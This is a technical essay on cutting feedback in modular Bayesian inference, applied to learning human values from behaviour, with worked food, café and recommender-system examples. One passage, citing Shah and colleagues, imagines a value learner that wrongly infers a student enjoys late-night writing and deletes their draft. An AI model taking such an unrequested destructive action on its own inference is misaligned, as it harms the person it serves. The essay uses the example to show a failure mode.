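Statisticians cut feedback in practice before they had a general definition of it. Pompe and colleagues trace one line of work to drug modelling, where Lunn and colleagues (2009) estimated the concentration of a drug in the body without feedback from its measured effects. Another line began with computer models of physical systems, the main subject of a 2009 paper on modularisation by Liu, Bayarri and Berger. Plummer recalls in the acknowledgements that his interest dates from a talk Nicky Best gave on the subject in 2006.

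Older methods outside Bayesian statistics use a similar idea. Economists have long used two-step estimators, which fit one part of a model and then insert the result into the next. Researchers with missing data often use multiple imputation, in which they fill in the missing values several times at random, analyse each completed data set, and pool the results. This also passes uncertainty forward without letting the final analysis change the filled-in values.

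The two modules can share a data set. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (Nott, Drovandi and Frazier, 2023) reworks an example by Liu, Bayarri and Berger that has 100 groups with ten measurements each. The model assumes that the true group averages follow a bell curve around zero, but the first group's true average is 10, about seven standard deviations out. A joint analysis can make this outlier less surprising by treating the first group's measurements as very noisy, even though they are no noisier than the others.

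Nott and colleagues therefore split the data into two summaries, treating the spread of the measurements within each group as trusted and the group averages as suspect. In 100 simulated data sets, the cut posterior estimated the noise in the first group more accurately than the joint posterior did. The same division could suit a value learner with only one record of behaviour, if its designer trusts one feature of that record more than another.

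### Why ordinary samplers fail

Few posteriors have a convenient formula, so statisticians usually approximate them by drawing samples. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes a random walk through the possible parameter values, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. In the widely used Metropolis version, the computer proposes a move and uses the ratio of the new value's probability to the old value's to decide whether to accept it. Constant factors cancel in this ratio, so the computer doesn't have to calculate them.

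The cut posterior lacks this advantage. Its density is the joint posterior's density divided by the feedback term, up to a constant. The feedback term changes with θ₁, so it doesn't cancel, and computing it at each value of θ₁ requires averaging over all possible values of θ₂. A sampler that works directly on the cut posterior would therefore have to calculate the feedback term, even though the cut is meant to remove it.

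WinBUGS and OpenBUGS, two widely used programs for Bayesian statistics, offer a cut function that seems to avoid the problem. They update one parameter at a time, given the current values of the others. With the cut on, they ignore Y when updating θ₁, then update θ₂ as usual. Plummer compares the function to a "valve" that stops feedback.

The procedure is correct if every update is an exact draw from the right distribution. Exact draws of θ₂ are rarely possible, so the program usually takes a Metropolis step, which starts from the old θ₂ and may not move far. An ordinary sampler remains correct with such small steps because every update preserves the same joint distribution. In the cut version, the program updates θ₁ without using θ₂, and each step for θ₂ then starts from a value generated under the previous θ₁ and may not adjust fully to the new one.

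The food example shows how large the resulting error can be. With a flat prior on the effect of the shop, the correct answer is −0.50 ± 0.10. Suppose the program draws a fresh θ₁ each time, then moves θ₂ a tenth of the way towards its new target and adds just enough random noise to be correct if θ₁ were fixed. In the long run, it gives −0.50 ± 0.04. If it moves θ₂ halfway each time, it gives −0.50 ± 0.07. Running the program for longer doesn't help, because the answer depends on the size of the steps.

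Plummer proved that the OpenBUGS algorithm does not converge to a well-defined distribution. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, recount that Lunn and colleagues already knew that the modified updates don't belong to any single joint distribution, but thought they could still be sensible. Plummer's result is more troubling for users, because two people with the same model and data can get different answers by choosing different step sizes. He improved the algorithm with tempered transitions, which move θ₁ to its new value in small stages and let θ₂ adjust at each one. He judged the results against multiple imputation, which he used as the gold standard.

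### Nested sampling and its cost

Nested sampling works the same way as multiple imputation. It first draws many values of θ₁ from the trusted posterior. For each value, it holds θ₁ fixed, runs a separate chain for θ₂ until the chain no longer depends on its starting point, and keeps the last value. The feedback term is constant while θ₁ is fixed, so it cancels within each chain.

The method is reliable but slow. With 1,000 values of θ₁ and 1,000 steps in each inner chain, it has to evaluate the suspect likelihood a million times. This is tolerable for the HPV model, whose likelihood is a short formula. It is much slower for a value learner that observes sequences of actions, because evaluating the likelihood requires solving a planning problem to find the total reward the person could expect after each action.

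Suppose θ₁ describes the reward function, θ₂ is the person's discount factor, and each planning problem takes one second to solve. Every inner step tries a new discount factor and so requires solving a new planning problem, which means a million inner steps take more than eleven days. An ordinary joint sampler with 10,000 steps would finish in under three hours. The inner chains are independent, so 1,000 processors could run them all in about 17 minutes, but the total computation would be the same.

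Some choices of θ₂ require much less computation. Suppose θ₂ is only the rationality coefficient β, and the model values each action by what would follow if the person acted optimally afterwards. Then β doesn't affect those values, so one plan can be reused for a whole inner chain, which reduces the million planning problems to a thousand. If the model instead assumes that the person expects to make mistakes later as well, β does affect the values, and each new β requires a new plan.

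Frazier and Nott replace each inner chain with a normal distribution. For a given θ₁, they centre the distribution on the best-fitting θ₂, set its width by how sharply the fit worsens on either side, and draw θ₂ from it. They proved that this approximation becomes accurate as the data grow. In the HPV example, they drew 1,000 sets of prevalences and compared the normal draws with nearly exact ones. The average distance between the two was 0.004 for a and 0.062 for b. The overall distribution of a and b was clearly not normal, but the method still reproduced its shape, because a mixture of different normal distributions can be lopsided.

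Approximating θ₁ and θ₂ together with a single normal distribution takes even less computation, since it needs only one optimisation per module and some derivatives. Pompe and colleagues proved that the approximation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. A normal distribution cannot represent a skewed posterior, so in the HPV example the approximation was reasonably accurate overall but missed the skew.

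Variational methods approximate a posterior by optimisation instead of sampling. The analyst chooses a flexible family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to match the target as closely as possible. For a cut posterior, the analyst first fits a distribution for θ₁ to the trusted data, then holds it fixed while fitting a distribution for θ₂ given θ₁. The feedback term doesn't depend on θ₂, so it drops out of the second fit. Nott and colleagues cite two groups that have developed such methods. Once fitted, the approximation produces new samples with very little computation, which would suit a learner that has to use its posterior often. Fitting still requires many likelihood evaluations, and a family that is too simple can miss part of the posterior.

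### The posterior bootstrap

The posterior bootstrap, which Pompe and colleagues adapted to modular models, produces each sample by refitting the model to randomly reweighted data. When the two data sets are independent, one round has four steps:

1. Give each trusted observation a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Find the θ₁ that best fits the weighted trusted data.
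3. Give each suspect observation a random weight in the same way.
4. Holding θ₁ fixed, find the θ₂ that best fits the weighted suspect data.

Repeating the round many times gives a spread of values for θ₁ and θ₂. If the two modules describe the same individuals, each individual gets the same weight in both, so the procedure reflects any connection between the two sets of measurements. The analyst can also include the priors in the fits. The rounds can run in parallel, and each requires two optimisations instead of a long chain.

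The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the actual scatter of the choices, while the cut posterior relies on the learner's assumptions about that scatter. In the food example, the learner assumes that the random error has a standard deviation of 1. If the real figure were 2, the cut posterior for the person's preference would still have a standard deviation of 0.10, but the bootstrap would give about 0.20.

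Pompe and colleagues tested the cut posterior and the bootstrap on a simple model with two parameters, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 observations each. They measured how often each method's 95% intervals contained the value that two-step fitting would reach with unlimited data. When the suspect module assumed too little noise and left out a correlation between the two sets of data, the cut posterior's intervals contained this value 90% of the time for θ₂ and only 84% of the time for the sum of θ₁ and θ₂. The figure for the bootstrap was 94% in both cases. To save time, the test used the normal approximation to the cut posterior. When the suspect module is wrong, the value of θ₂ that two-step fitting would reach may be far from the truth, so even intervals that reliably contain it can mislead.

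Another of their examples estimates the effect of job training on income when people were not assigned to training at random. The trusted module estimates each person's probability of receiving training from their background. The suspect module divides people into five equal groups by that probability and compares incomes within each group. A small change in the trusted module's estimates usually moves nobody into a different group, so the suspect module's fit stays constant until someone moves, and then it jumps. The single normal approximation depends on the slopes of that fit, which are zero almost everywhere, so it would entirely ignore the uncertainty in the trusted module. The bootstrap does not have this problem and gave results close to those of the cut posterior. A value learner might face the same difficulty, because the best plan for a reward function also stays the same over a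 range of rewards and then changes abruptly.

Pompe and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for intervals with reliable coverage, and the cut posterior for small samples, because the theory supporting the bootstrap relies on large ones. They also suggest comparing the bootstrap with the normal approximation, since a large difference suggests misspecification. Their theorems assume that one setting of the parameters fits clearly better than all others. Reward inference often violates this assumption, because different reward functions can lead to identical behaviour. Repeated optimisation might then return whichever of these functions the search reaches first, and so understate the learner's uncertainty.

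### More than two modules

A realistic value learner would have several modules, and the boundaries between them may not be obvious. Liu and Goudie define a module by starting from a chosen group of observations. The analyst draws the model as a diagram, with arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it, and follows the arrows backwards from the observations. Every unknown along the way belongs to the module, and each path ends when it reaches an observation outside the group. The module contains everything needed for ordinary Bayesian inference on those observations. Modules can overlap, because the same unknown may influence several groups.

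The analyst then ranks the groups by reliability, as far as the structure of the diagram allows. Each module learns its remaining parameters from its own data, and takes the parameters it shares with earlier modules from them. With three modules in order of trust, and θ_A, θ_B and θ_C as the parameters that each one adds, the cut posterior is

p_cut = p(θ_A | X_A) · p(θ_B | θ_A, X_B) · p(θ_C | θ_A, θ_B, X_C)

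The order can matter a great deal. In one of Liu and Goudie's examples, a large study records people's health and a rough measure of their exposure to a hazard. A small, careful study of other people records both the rough measure and the true exposure. If the careful study comes first, it determines how the rough measure relates to the true exposure, and the large study then estimates the effect on health. In the opposite order, the careful study has no influence, because the module for the large study already contains every unknown in the model.

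A cut can also protect a parameter from the data in its own module. Liu and Goudie describe a model that attributes salmonella cases to different foods. The expected number of cases depends on a product of four unknown quantities. Doubling one and halving another leaves the expected number unchanged, so case counts alone cannot separate them. The analysts learn one quantity, the share of each bacterial subtype in each food, from food samples alone. They keep another, the total exposure from each food, at its prior distribution, and use the case counts to estimate only the remaining two. Noisy rationality has a similar ambiguity, because β and the reward enter the formula only as a product.

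Cutting stops errors in later modules from affecting the estimates in earlier ones. Liu and Goudie illustrate this with a sequence of observations in which each period's parameter also affects the next period's data, through a function that the analyst has slightly misspecified. If later data cannot influence earlier parameters, the resulting bias averages out to roughly zero across possible sets of background variables, which ordinary inference does not guarantee. An error in one period still affects the estimates for later periods, so the modules containing the most reliable knowledge should come first.

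### Loss functions in place of likelihoods

Sometimes an analyst can say what a good prediction is without being able to give a probability for every possible observation. Generalised Bayesian inference replaces the likelihood with a loss function, which measures how badly each parameter value fits the data:

new belief ∝ prior · exp(−ν · total loss)

The learning rate ν sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and ν is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' theorem.

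Frazier and Nott extend the cut to this setting. The trusted module can keep its likelihood while the suspect module uses a loss, and the definition of the cut posterior is otherwise the same. The two modules may need different learning rates, since their losses may be on different scales. The analyst can set the trusted module's rate using the trusted data alone, then fix θ₁ at its estimate and set the suspect module's rate using the suspect data. If the trusted module has a sound likelihood, its learning rate can be 1.

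A loss function can also help diagnose what is wrong with the suspect module. In the HPV example, Frazier and Nott replaced the Poisson likelihood with a loss that allows the number of cancer cases to vary more, trying variances 75 and 150 times the Poisson value. Even at 150 times, which makes the standard deviation about twelve times larger, the joint posterior remained implausible under the cut posterior. Extra random variation could explain the conflict only if it were even larger than this, so the straight line itself is a more likely cause.

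Pompe and colleagues emphasise that changing the loss and cutting feedback are different remedies. A robust loss can reduce the influence of a few strange shop choices, but if temptation affects all 1,000 choices, the typical choice is biased too. Only a cut prevents the whole shop record from changing the learner's estimate of the person's preferences.

### When nobody knows which data are suspect

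All these methods assume that the analyst can identify which observations belong to the suspect module. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (Autenrieth, Karchev and colleagues, October 2026) extends modular inference to data in which sound and suspect observations are mixed. Its main application is in astronomy, where one type of exploding star, the type Ia supernova, is useful for measuring the expansion of the universe. Surveys also pick up other stellar explosions that are harder to model and often hard to tell apart from type Ia supernovae.

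A full Bayesian model would infer the type of each explosion and the expansion of the universe together, and a poor model of the other explosions would distort both. Autenrieth and colleagues instead take the probability of each type from a separate classifier and do not let the rest of the model revise it. To leave suspect observations out of the main analysis, they draw a type for every observation from the classifier's probabilities, keep the observations whose drawn type is trusted, and fit an ordinary posterior to them. They repeat this many times and average the posteriors with equal weight.

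The classifier must satisfy a calibration condition. Among observations with the same value of Y, the data used in the main analysis, its average probability for each type must equal the true share of that type. It can still be wrong about individual observations. Suppose a record mixes planned and impulsive food choices, and most evening choices are impulsive. A classifier that uses only the time of day might give every evening choice a 30% chance of being planned. But an evening choice of cake is less likely to be planned than an evening choice of salad, so the choices treated as planned would include too much cake, and the learner would underestimate the person's preference for healthy food.

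A more accurate classifier can therefore give worse results. In a simulation with 5,000 observations of three types, a classifier that ignored Y identified the correct type 66% of the time but led to a biased estimate of the quantity of interest. A classifier that used only Y was correct 55% of the time, but it met the calibration condition and led to an unbiased estimate.

In a test on about 5,000 simulated type Ia supernovae, with other explosions making up a third of the whole sample, the method recovered the correct expansion history with both classifiers tried. Both were approximately calibrated and had trained on about 4,500 explosions of known type. The classifier with less information gave a result about 20% less precise. Astronomers can establish an explosion's type by studying its light in detail, but a designer who wants to separate considered choices from impulsive ones has no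 comparable test, and would first have to decide what counts as a considered choice.

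## Where a value learner could be cut

A designer using a two-module cut has to decide which quantity to protect. In a value learner, it could be the behaviour model, the reward function or the learner's knowledge of the world, and each choice has a different drawback.

| What the cut protects | Trusted evidence | Suspect evidence | What the learner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour model | Choices in calibration tasks | Everyday choices | Everyday evidence about how the person chooses |
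| The reward function | Considered choices or explicit feedback | Everyday behaviour, such as clicks | Abundant evidence about values |
| Facts about the world | Sensors, maps and records | People's actions, read as evidence about the world | Things that people know and sensors miss |

### Protecting the behaviour model

In a calibration task, the learner already knows the person's reward function, as in a game that awards one point for one option and nothing for the other. The choices in these tasks are the trusted data, and θ₁ is the behaviour model, which describes how the person chooses. Everyday choices are the suspect data, and θ₂ is the reward function behind them. The learner estimates θ₁ from the calibration tasks, then infers θ₂ from everyday choices without revising θ₁.

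Suppose a person picks the better option in the game 88% of the time. Under noisy rationality, this implies a β of 2. If the same person chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time, the learner infers that tea is worth 0.5 more to them. A learner that assumed a β of 1 would have inferred a difference of 1. Everyday choices alone could not have shown which estimate is right, because they cannot separate β from the reward.

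The cut matters when the learner's model of everyday rewards is too simple. Suppose a person drinks coffee every morning and tea every afternoon, but the learner's reward function ignores the time of day. In the learner's data, each drink is chosen half the time. If the learner's prior favours clear preferences, joint inference can partly explain this pattern by lowering β, which means treating the person's choices as noisier. The learner would then treat the person's other choices as weaker evidence too. With a cut, β stays at 2, and the learner infers that the person is indifferent between the drinks. This is still wrong, but the error doesn't affect the estimate of the person's reliability.

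Calibration may need to cover more than β. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Noisy rationality does not distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that wrongly attributes the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again. Tasks with known payoffs for meeting a deadline would let the learner measure the planning error directly.

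The main weakness of this placement is that people may behave differently outside the calibration tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably have special habits for particular kinds of task. The assumption may also hold better for some biases than for others. In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) found that a fitted β varied little between reward functions for short-sighted people, but more for optimistic people.

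The cut cannot correct a failure of this kind, because it keeps errors in the reward function out of the behaviour model but still lets errors in the behaviour model distort the inferred rewards. If the person's β is 2 in the game but 1 at the café, a learner that uses the game's β in both places will infer every café preference at half its true strength. Even a good calibration does not remove the worst-case risk that Hong and colleagues identified.

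### Protecting the reward function

The food example cuts the learner in a different place, between the considered choices and the shop record. The learner therefore loses any information about the person's values that the 1,000 shop choices could have provided.

Recommender systems face the same problem on a large scale, because they collect far more clicks than considered opinions. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) note that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They built a model for millions of Twitter users in which value is a hidden yes-or-no quantity. They chose one explicit signal, clicking "See less often" on a tweet, as the anchor, and assumed that a user who clicks it does not value that tweet.

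A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a designer can use an anchor to interpret other behaviour. Suppose users click "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and only on tweets they don't value. If the designer assumes that users value half of all tweets, then users click the button on 2% of the tweets they don't value. Suppose the rate is 0.2% among tweets that users retweeted. That is a tenth of 2%, so users don't value about 10% of the tweets they retweet and value the other 90%. If the rate is 0.8% among tweets that users clicked on, they value about 60% of those.

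This calculation assumes that the chance of using the button depends only on whether the user values the tweet. The full method also lets other behaviour affect that chance, so it requires knowing how often that behaviour occurs with valued and unvalued tweets. Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with algorithmic ones, assuming that the algorithmic ones contained more valuable tweets. They warn that this method is rough. If the algorithm's designers had optimised it for clicks, for example, users might click more on its recommendations without valuing them more.

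In the fitted model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. This order is plausible, but Milli and colleagues had no record of true value to compare it with. They had built the model because they doubted that engagement measures value, so they did not judge it by engagement either and instead assessed its validity qualitatively.

Their method has a similar effect to a formal cut, because clicks and retweets cannot change what "See less often" means. It is not a formal cut, because the designer fixes the anchor's meaning instead of having the model learn it from a trusted module.

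*MAVRL* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets every type of feedback revise a single shared reward function, each through its own likelihood. In simulated environments, combining several types improved both the inferred rewards and the resulting behaviour. However, the feedback was synthetic, and *MAVRL* leaves to future work the systematic biases of real human feedback, which are the reason a designer might want a cut.

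### Protecting facts about the world

A learner can also leave its beliefs about the world unchanged when it observes people's behaviour. In the icy path example, a learner with the wrong model of walkers lowered the probability of ice from 95% to 0.3%, when the correct figure was 73%. With a cut, the learner would have stayed at 95%, which is too high but much closer to that figure.

When the behaviour model is good, the same cut discards useful information. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, consider a self-driving car whose view of a pedestrian is blocked by another car. The driver of that car can see the pedestrian, so the driver's actions are evidence about what is there. They combine this evidence with the car's own sensors by Bayes' theorem:

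P(map | sensors, action) ∝ P(action | map) · P(map | sensors)

The map describes which parts of the road are occupied. A cut would remove the feedback term, P(action | map). Suppose the sensors alone give a 10% chance that someone is behind the other car, and that its driver brakes 90% of the time if someone is there and 10% of the time otherwise. When the driver brakes, the chance rises to 50%, but with a cut it would stay at 10%.

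To learn how drivers react, Afolabi and colleagues had five people each drive for about an hour in a simulator. In half of the 1,440 trials, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. The researchers sorted the drivers' recent movements into ten typical patterns and counted how often each occurred when a given patch of road was occupied. Maps made with these patterns were better than those made with standard methods that ignore drivers' behaviour. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) later extended the idea to several drivers at once, with a method fast enough to run in real time.

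A learner can know the world accurately without knowing what a person believes about it. The woman who walks past the café acts on her belief that it opens at ten, whether or not it does. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on value learning, argues that the problem extends to values themselves, because people value things as they appear in their own picture of the world. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, no sensor can establish what would satisfy that wish. People also care about strangers their choices will never affect, so their behaviour cannot show how much they care.

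The simulator study had an advantage that value learners lack. The researchers knew where the pedestrian was, so they could measure how drivers react and check their model's conclusions.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Without such a check, behaviour alone cannot separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for a learner that already knows everything a person would do in every situation. They call this complete description the person's policy, π. A planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function R into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner's task is to find a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy:

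p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. The observed behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Three extreme pairs show how little a perfect fit means:

- **A planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything.** The woman wants nothing and walks past the café because that is what she does.
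- **A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.** Everything she does is exactly what she wants, including her slips and bad habits.
- **A planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.** She hates everything she does and does it anyway.

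Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Every pair, including the true one, also has a negated version. If a woman wants coffee and pursues it fairly well, her behaviour is equally consistent with wanting to avoid coffee and being systematically bad at avoiding it.

More observations would not help, since the learner already knows the whole policy. Acting cautiously offers little protection either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret, the reward it misses by not acting optimally, is at least half the worst possible regret.

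Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that this doesn't eliminate the degenerate pairs:

1. A program that describes any fitting pair can produce the policy with one short extra step, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
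2. A program that produces the policy can describe each degenerate pair with a few short extra steps, because the degenerate pairs simply copy the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these extra steps are short. Negating a pair requires only two minus signs, so a reward function and its opposite are about equally simple. The method still fails if it counts a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if it requires the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, because one degenerate pair can apply in some situations and another in the rest.

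Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational.

This part of the argument is weaker because the true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe the policy, if something like a planner and a reward function really does produce human behaviour. A similar argument could be made about physics, where a "law" that merely lists everything that happens would fit every observation. But a physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that makes the right ones, whereas a value learner has to separate the reward function from the planner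 correctly. The result about negated pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone is unreliable.

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of behaviour would eventually let the learner imitate the person perfectly, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of mistakes that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard, and predictive accuracy does not identify those parts. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place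 to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

A cut can keep the assumptions behind one source of evidence from affecting another, but the decision about which source to trust has to come from outside the data. A thermometer needs no behaviour model, but its readings contain no information about anyone's values. Evidence about values always depends on an assumption about how values produce it. Even the choices made a week ahead count as evidence only if one assumes that people plan in line with what they want.

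### Where trust could come from

**Known rewards.** An experimenter can pay people for correct choices and assume that they want the money. This rules out the negated pair for that task, because the preferred outcome is given. It doesn't settle how people behave elsewhere, since a planner that responds to rewards only in the experiment would fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore also have to assume that people plan similarly in similar environments. They also consider replacing known rewards with the assumption that people are close to optimal. This rules out the negated pair without an experiment, but it is a favourable assumption about human competence.

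**Elicited beliefs.** A learner could ask the woman when she thinks the café opens. If she says ten, her walking past at nine is no longer evidence that she dislikes coffee. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) found in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* that people's internal models influence the feedback they give, whether they compare options, correct a path or switch a system off. Asking about beliefs could therefore remove a source of error, and a learner can also model an evaluator's beliefs explicitly. But beliefs are only one part of the planner, and two people who both know the café is open may walk past for different reasons.

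**Considered statements.** People can say what they value, but stating a value is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A designer can still decide that considered statements should take precedence over clicks and impulses. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about values or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and often agree, so people must already share some normative assumptions.

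Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. These aims are opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They would still have to know what each part of the procedure represented, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

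### Two-step estimation in economics

Economists have inferred preferences in separate stages for decades. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) estimates what people value from sequences of decisions whose consequences last for years. Earlier methods required solving the person's whole planning problem again for every set of parameters the analyst tried. Hotz and Miller avoided most of this work by first estimating how often people make each choice in each situation and how likely each outcome is after each choice. They then held these estimates fixed while estimating the parameters of the utility function, the economists' term for a reward function.

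The method works because choice probabilities reveal differences in value. In one of Hotz and Miller's examples, a couple decides each year whether to be sterilised, which permanently rules out having more children. Suppose 90% of couples in a given situation choose to wait. Under the same formula as noisy rationality with β = 1, the total value of waiting exceeds that of sterilisation by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Part of the value of waiting comes from choices the couple may make later. The analyst can calculate that part from the observed choices of older couples, without working out the best plan for every possible future. They used the method to study contraceptive choices in the 1975 National Fertility Survey.

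As in a cut, the utility parameters cannot revise the first-stage estimates. But Hotz and Miller separated the stages to save computation, and their first stage is credible mainly because it does not infer values. It only counts how often couples make each choice and how often births follow. The second stage infers utilities from these counts by assuming that couples maximise expected utility, apart from random influences the analyst cannot see. If couples misjudge their chances of having a child, the method will attribute some of the resulting behaviour to their preferences.

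Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume noisy rationality and treat the discount factor as known. Even with these assumptions, many reward functions produce the same behaviour, so the analyst has to add a convention, such as giving one action a reward of zero in every situation. One reward function that always fits is the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities. It gives the highest reward to whatever the person does most often, so it resembles the degenerate pair in which the woman wants whatever she does.

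Van der Laan and colleagues show that this reward function still gives the correct difference in value between two ways of acting in the same environment, provided the behavioural assumptions are right. An analyst can therefore sometimes compare courses of action without knowing the full reward function, but needs a behaviour model to do so.

### Direct applications

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have applied a formal cut posterior to reward inference. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) lists uses of cuts in pharmacology, air pollution research, causal inference and archaeology. The case for using cuts in value learning therefore rests on statistical theory, results from those other fields, and methods that similarly separate the stages of inference.

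*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest comparison of separate and joint estimation in reward inference. In its setting, a system learns a reward function from experts in one environment, such as drivers on a test track, and then has to act in another, such as city streets. The modular method estimates the reward function on the test track and freezes it before planning for the streets, while the coupled method solves both problems together. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but when data is limited, errors in solving the test-track problem carry over directly into the modular method's plan for the streets. The coupled method cancels most of this effect when the errors are small.

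A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the theory. However, Hao and colleagues assume that the experts are noisily rational, so their result shows what a learner can lose by separating the stages when its behaviour model is correct. It does not show whether separation helps when the model is wrong.

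## When joint inference does worse than a cut

A cut keeps a suspect record from biasing an estimate, but it also discards any information the record could have added. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on the size of the bias and the amount of trusted data. In the food example, a short calculation gives the exact point at which joint inference becomes worse than the cut.

### The break-even bias

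Let n₁ be the number of considered choices and n₂ the number of shop choices. As before, the random error in each choice has a standard deviation of 1, and the learner starts with a flat prior. The learner does not know that temptation adds a constant bias b to each shop choice.

Mean squared error is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth over many repetitions. It equals the squared bias plus the variance. The cut estimate is the average of the considered choices, which has no bias, so its mean squared error is just its variance, 1/n₁. The joint estimate averages all the choices. Shop choices make up a share n₂/(n₁ + n₂) of them, so

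joint mean squared error = (b · n₂/(n₁ + n₂))² + 1/(n₁ + n₂)

The joint estimate is worse when this exceeds 1/n₁. Rearranging gives

b² > 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

With 100 considered choices and 1,000 shop choices, the right-hand side is 0.011, so joint inference does worse whenever the bias is larger than about 0.105. The averages of the two records differ by 0.50. If temptation shifts shop choices by that much, the joint estimate has a mean squared error of 0.21, about 21 times that of the cut.

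| Considered choices | Shop choices | Bias above which the joint estimate is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.105 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.045 |

Once there is plenty of suspect data, adding more barely changes the threshold, because the threshold can never fall below 1/√n₁, the standard error of the cut estimate. Adding trusted data lowers the threshold, because the cut estimate improves and the learner gains less from using a biased source.

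When trusted data is very scarce, even a badly biased source can help. With only two considered choices, the cut estimate has a mean squared error of 0.50. Adding 1,000 shop choices with a bias of 0.5 halves that error. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) also notes that, in modular models generally, limited information from a misspecified module can reduce uncertainty without adding much bias when the trusted data provides little information about a parameter.

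Joint inference can lose far more than it can gain relative to the cut. With 100 considered choices and no bias in the shop, it reduces the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.0009, which is the lowest it can reach. Its error grows without limit as the bias grows, while the cut's error stays at 0.01. Even if there is a 95% chance that the shop has no bias and only a 5% chance that it has a bias of 0.5, the cut is slightly better on average.

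Mean squared error also doesn't measure how confident each estimate is. At the break-even bias of 0.105, the two estimates have the same mean squared error, but the joint posterior is much narrower. Its standard deviation is 0.03, while its centre is off by 0.095 on average, so its 95% interval contains the true value only 11% of the time.

### Modelling the bias instead

Adding a parameter for the effect of the shop, θ₂, can make a cut unnecessary. Suppose its prior is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The average of the shop choices then measures the person's preference, θ₁, with variance τ² + 1/n₂, where τ² allows for the unknown bias and 1/n₂ for random error. A single considered choice has variance 1, so the whole shop record counts for as much as k considered choices, where

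k = 1/(τ² + 1/n₂)

The joint estimate is a weighted average of the two records:

(n₁ · considered average + k · shop average) / (n₁ + k)

The joint estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(n₁ + k). If τ is 0.5, k is about 4, so the 1,000 shop choices have the same weight as four considered ones. The joint estimate is then 0.18 ± 0.10, close to the cut's 0.20 ± 0.10, and the learner is 97% sure that the person prefers the healthy option. The overconfident prior used earlier had a τ of 0.1, which makes k 91, so the shop choices had much more weight and the estimate fell to −0.04.

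The break-even condition for this model is

b² > 2τ² + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

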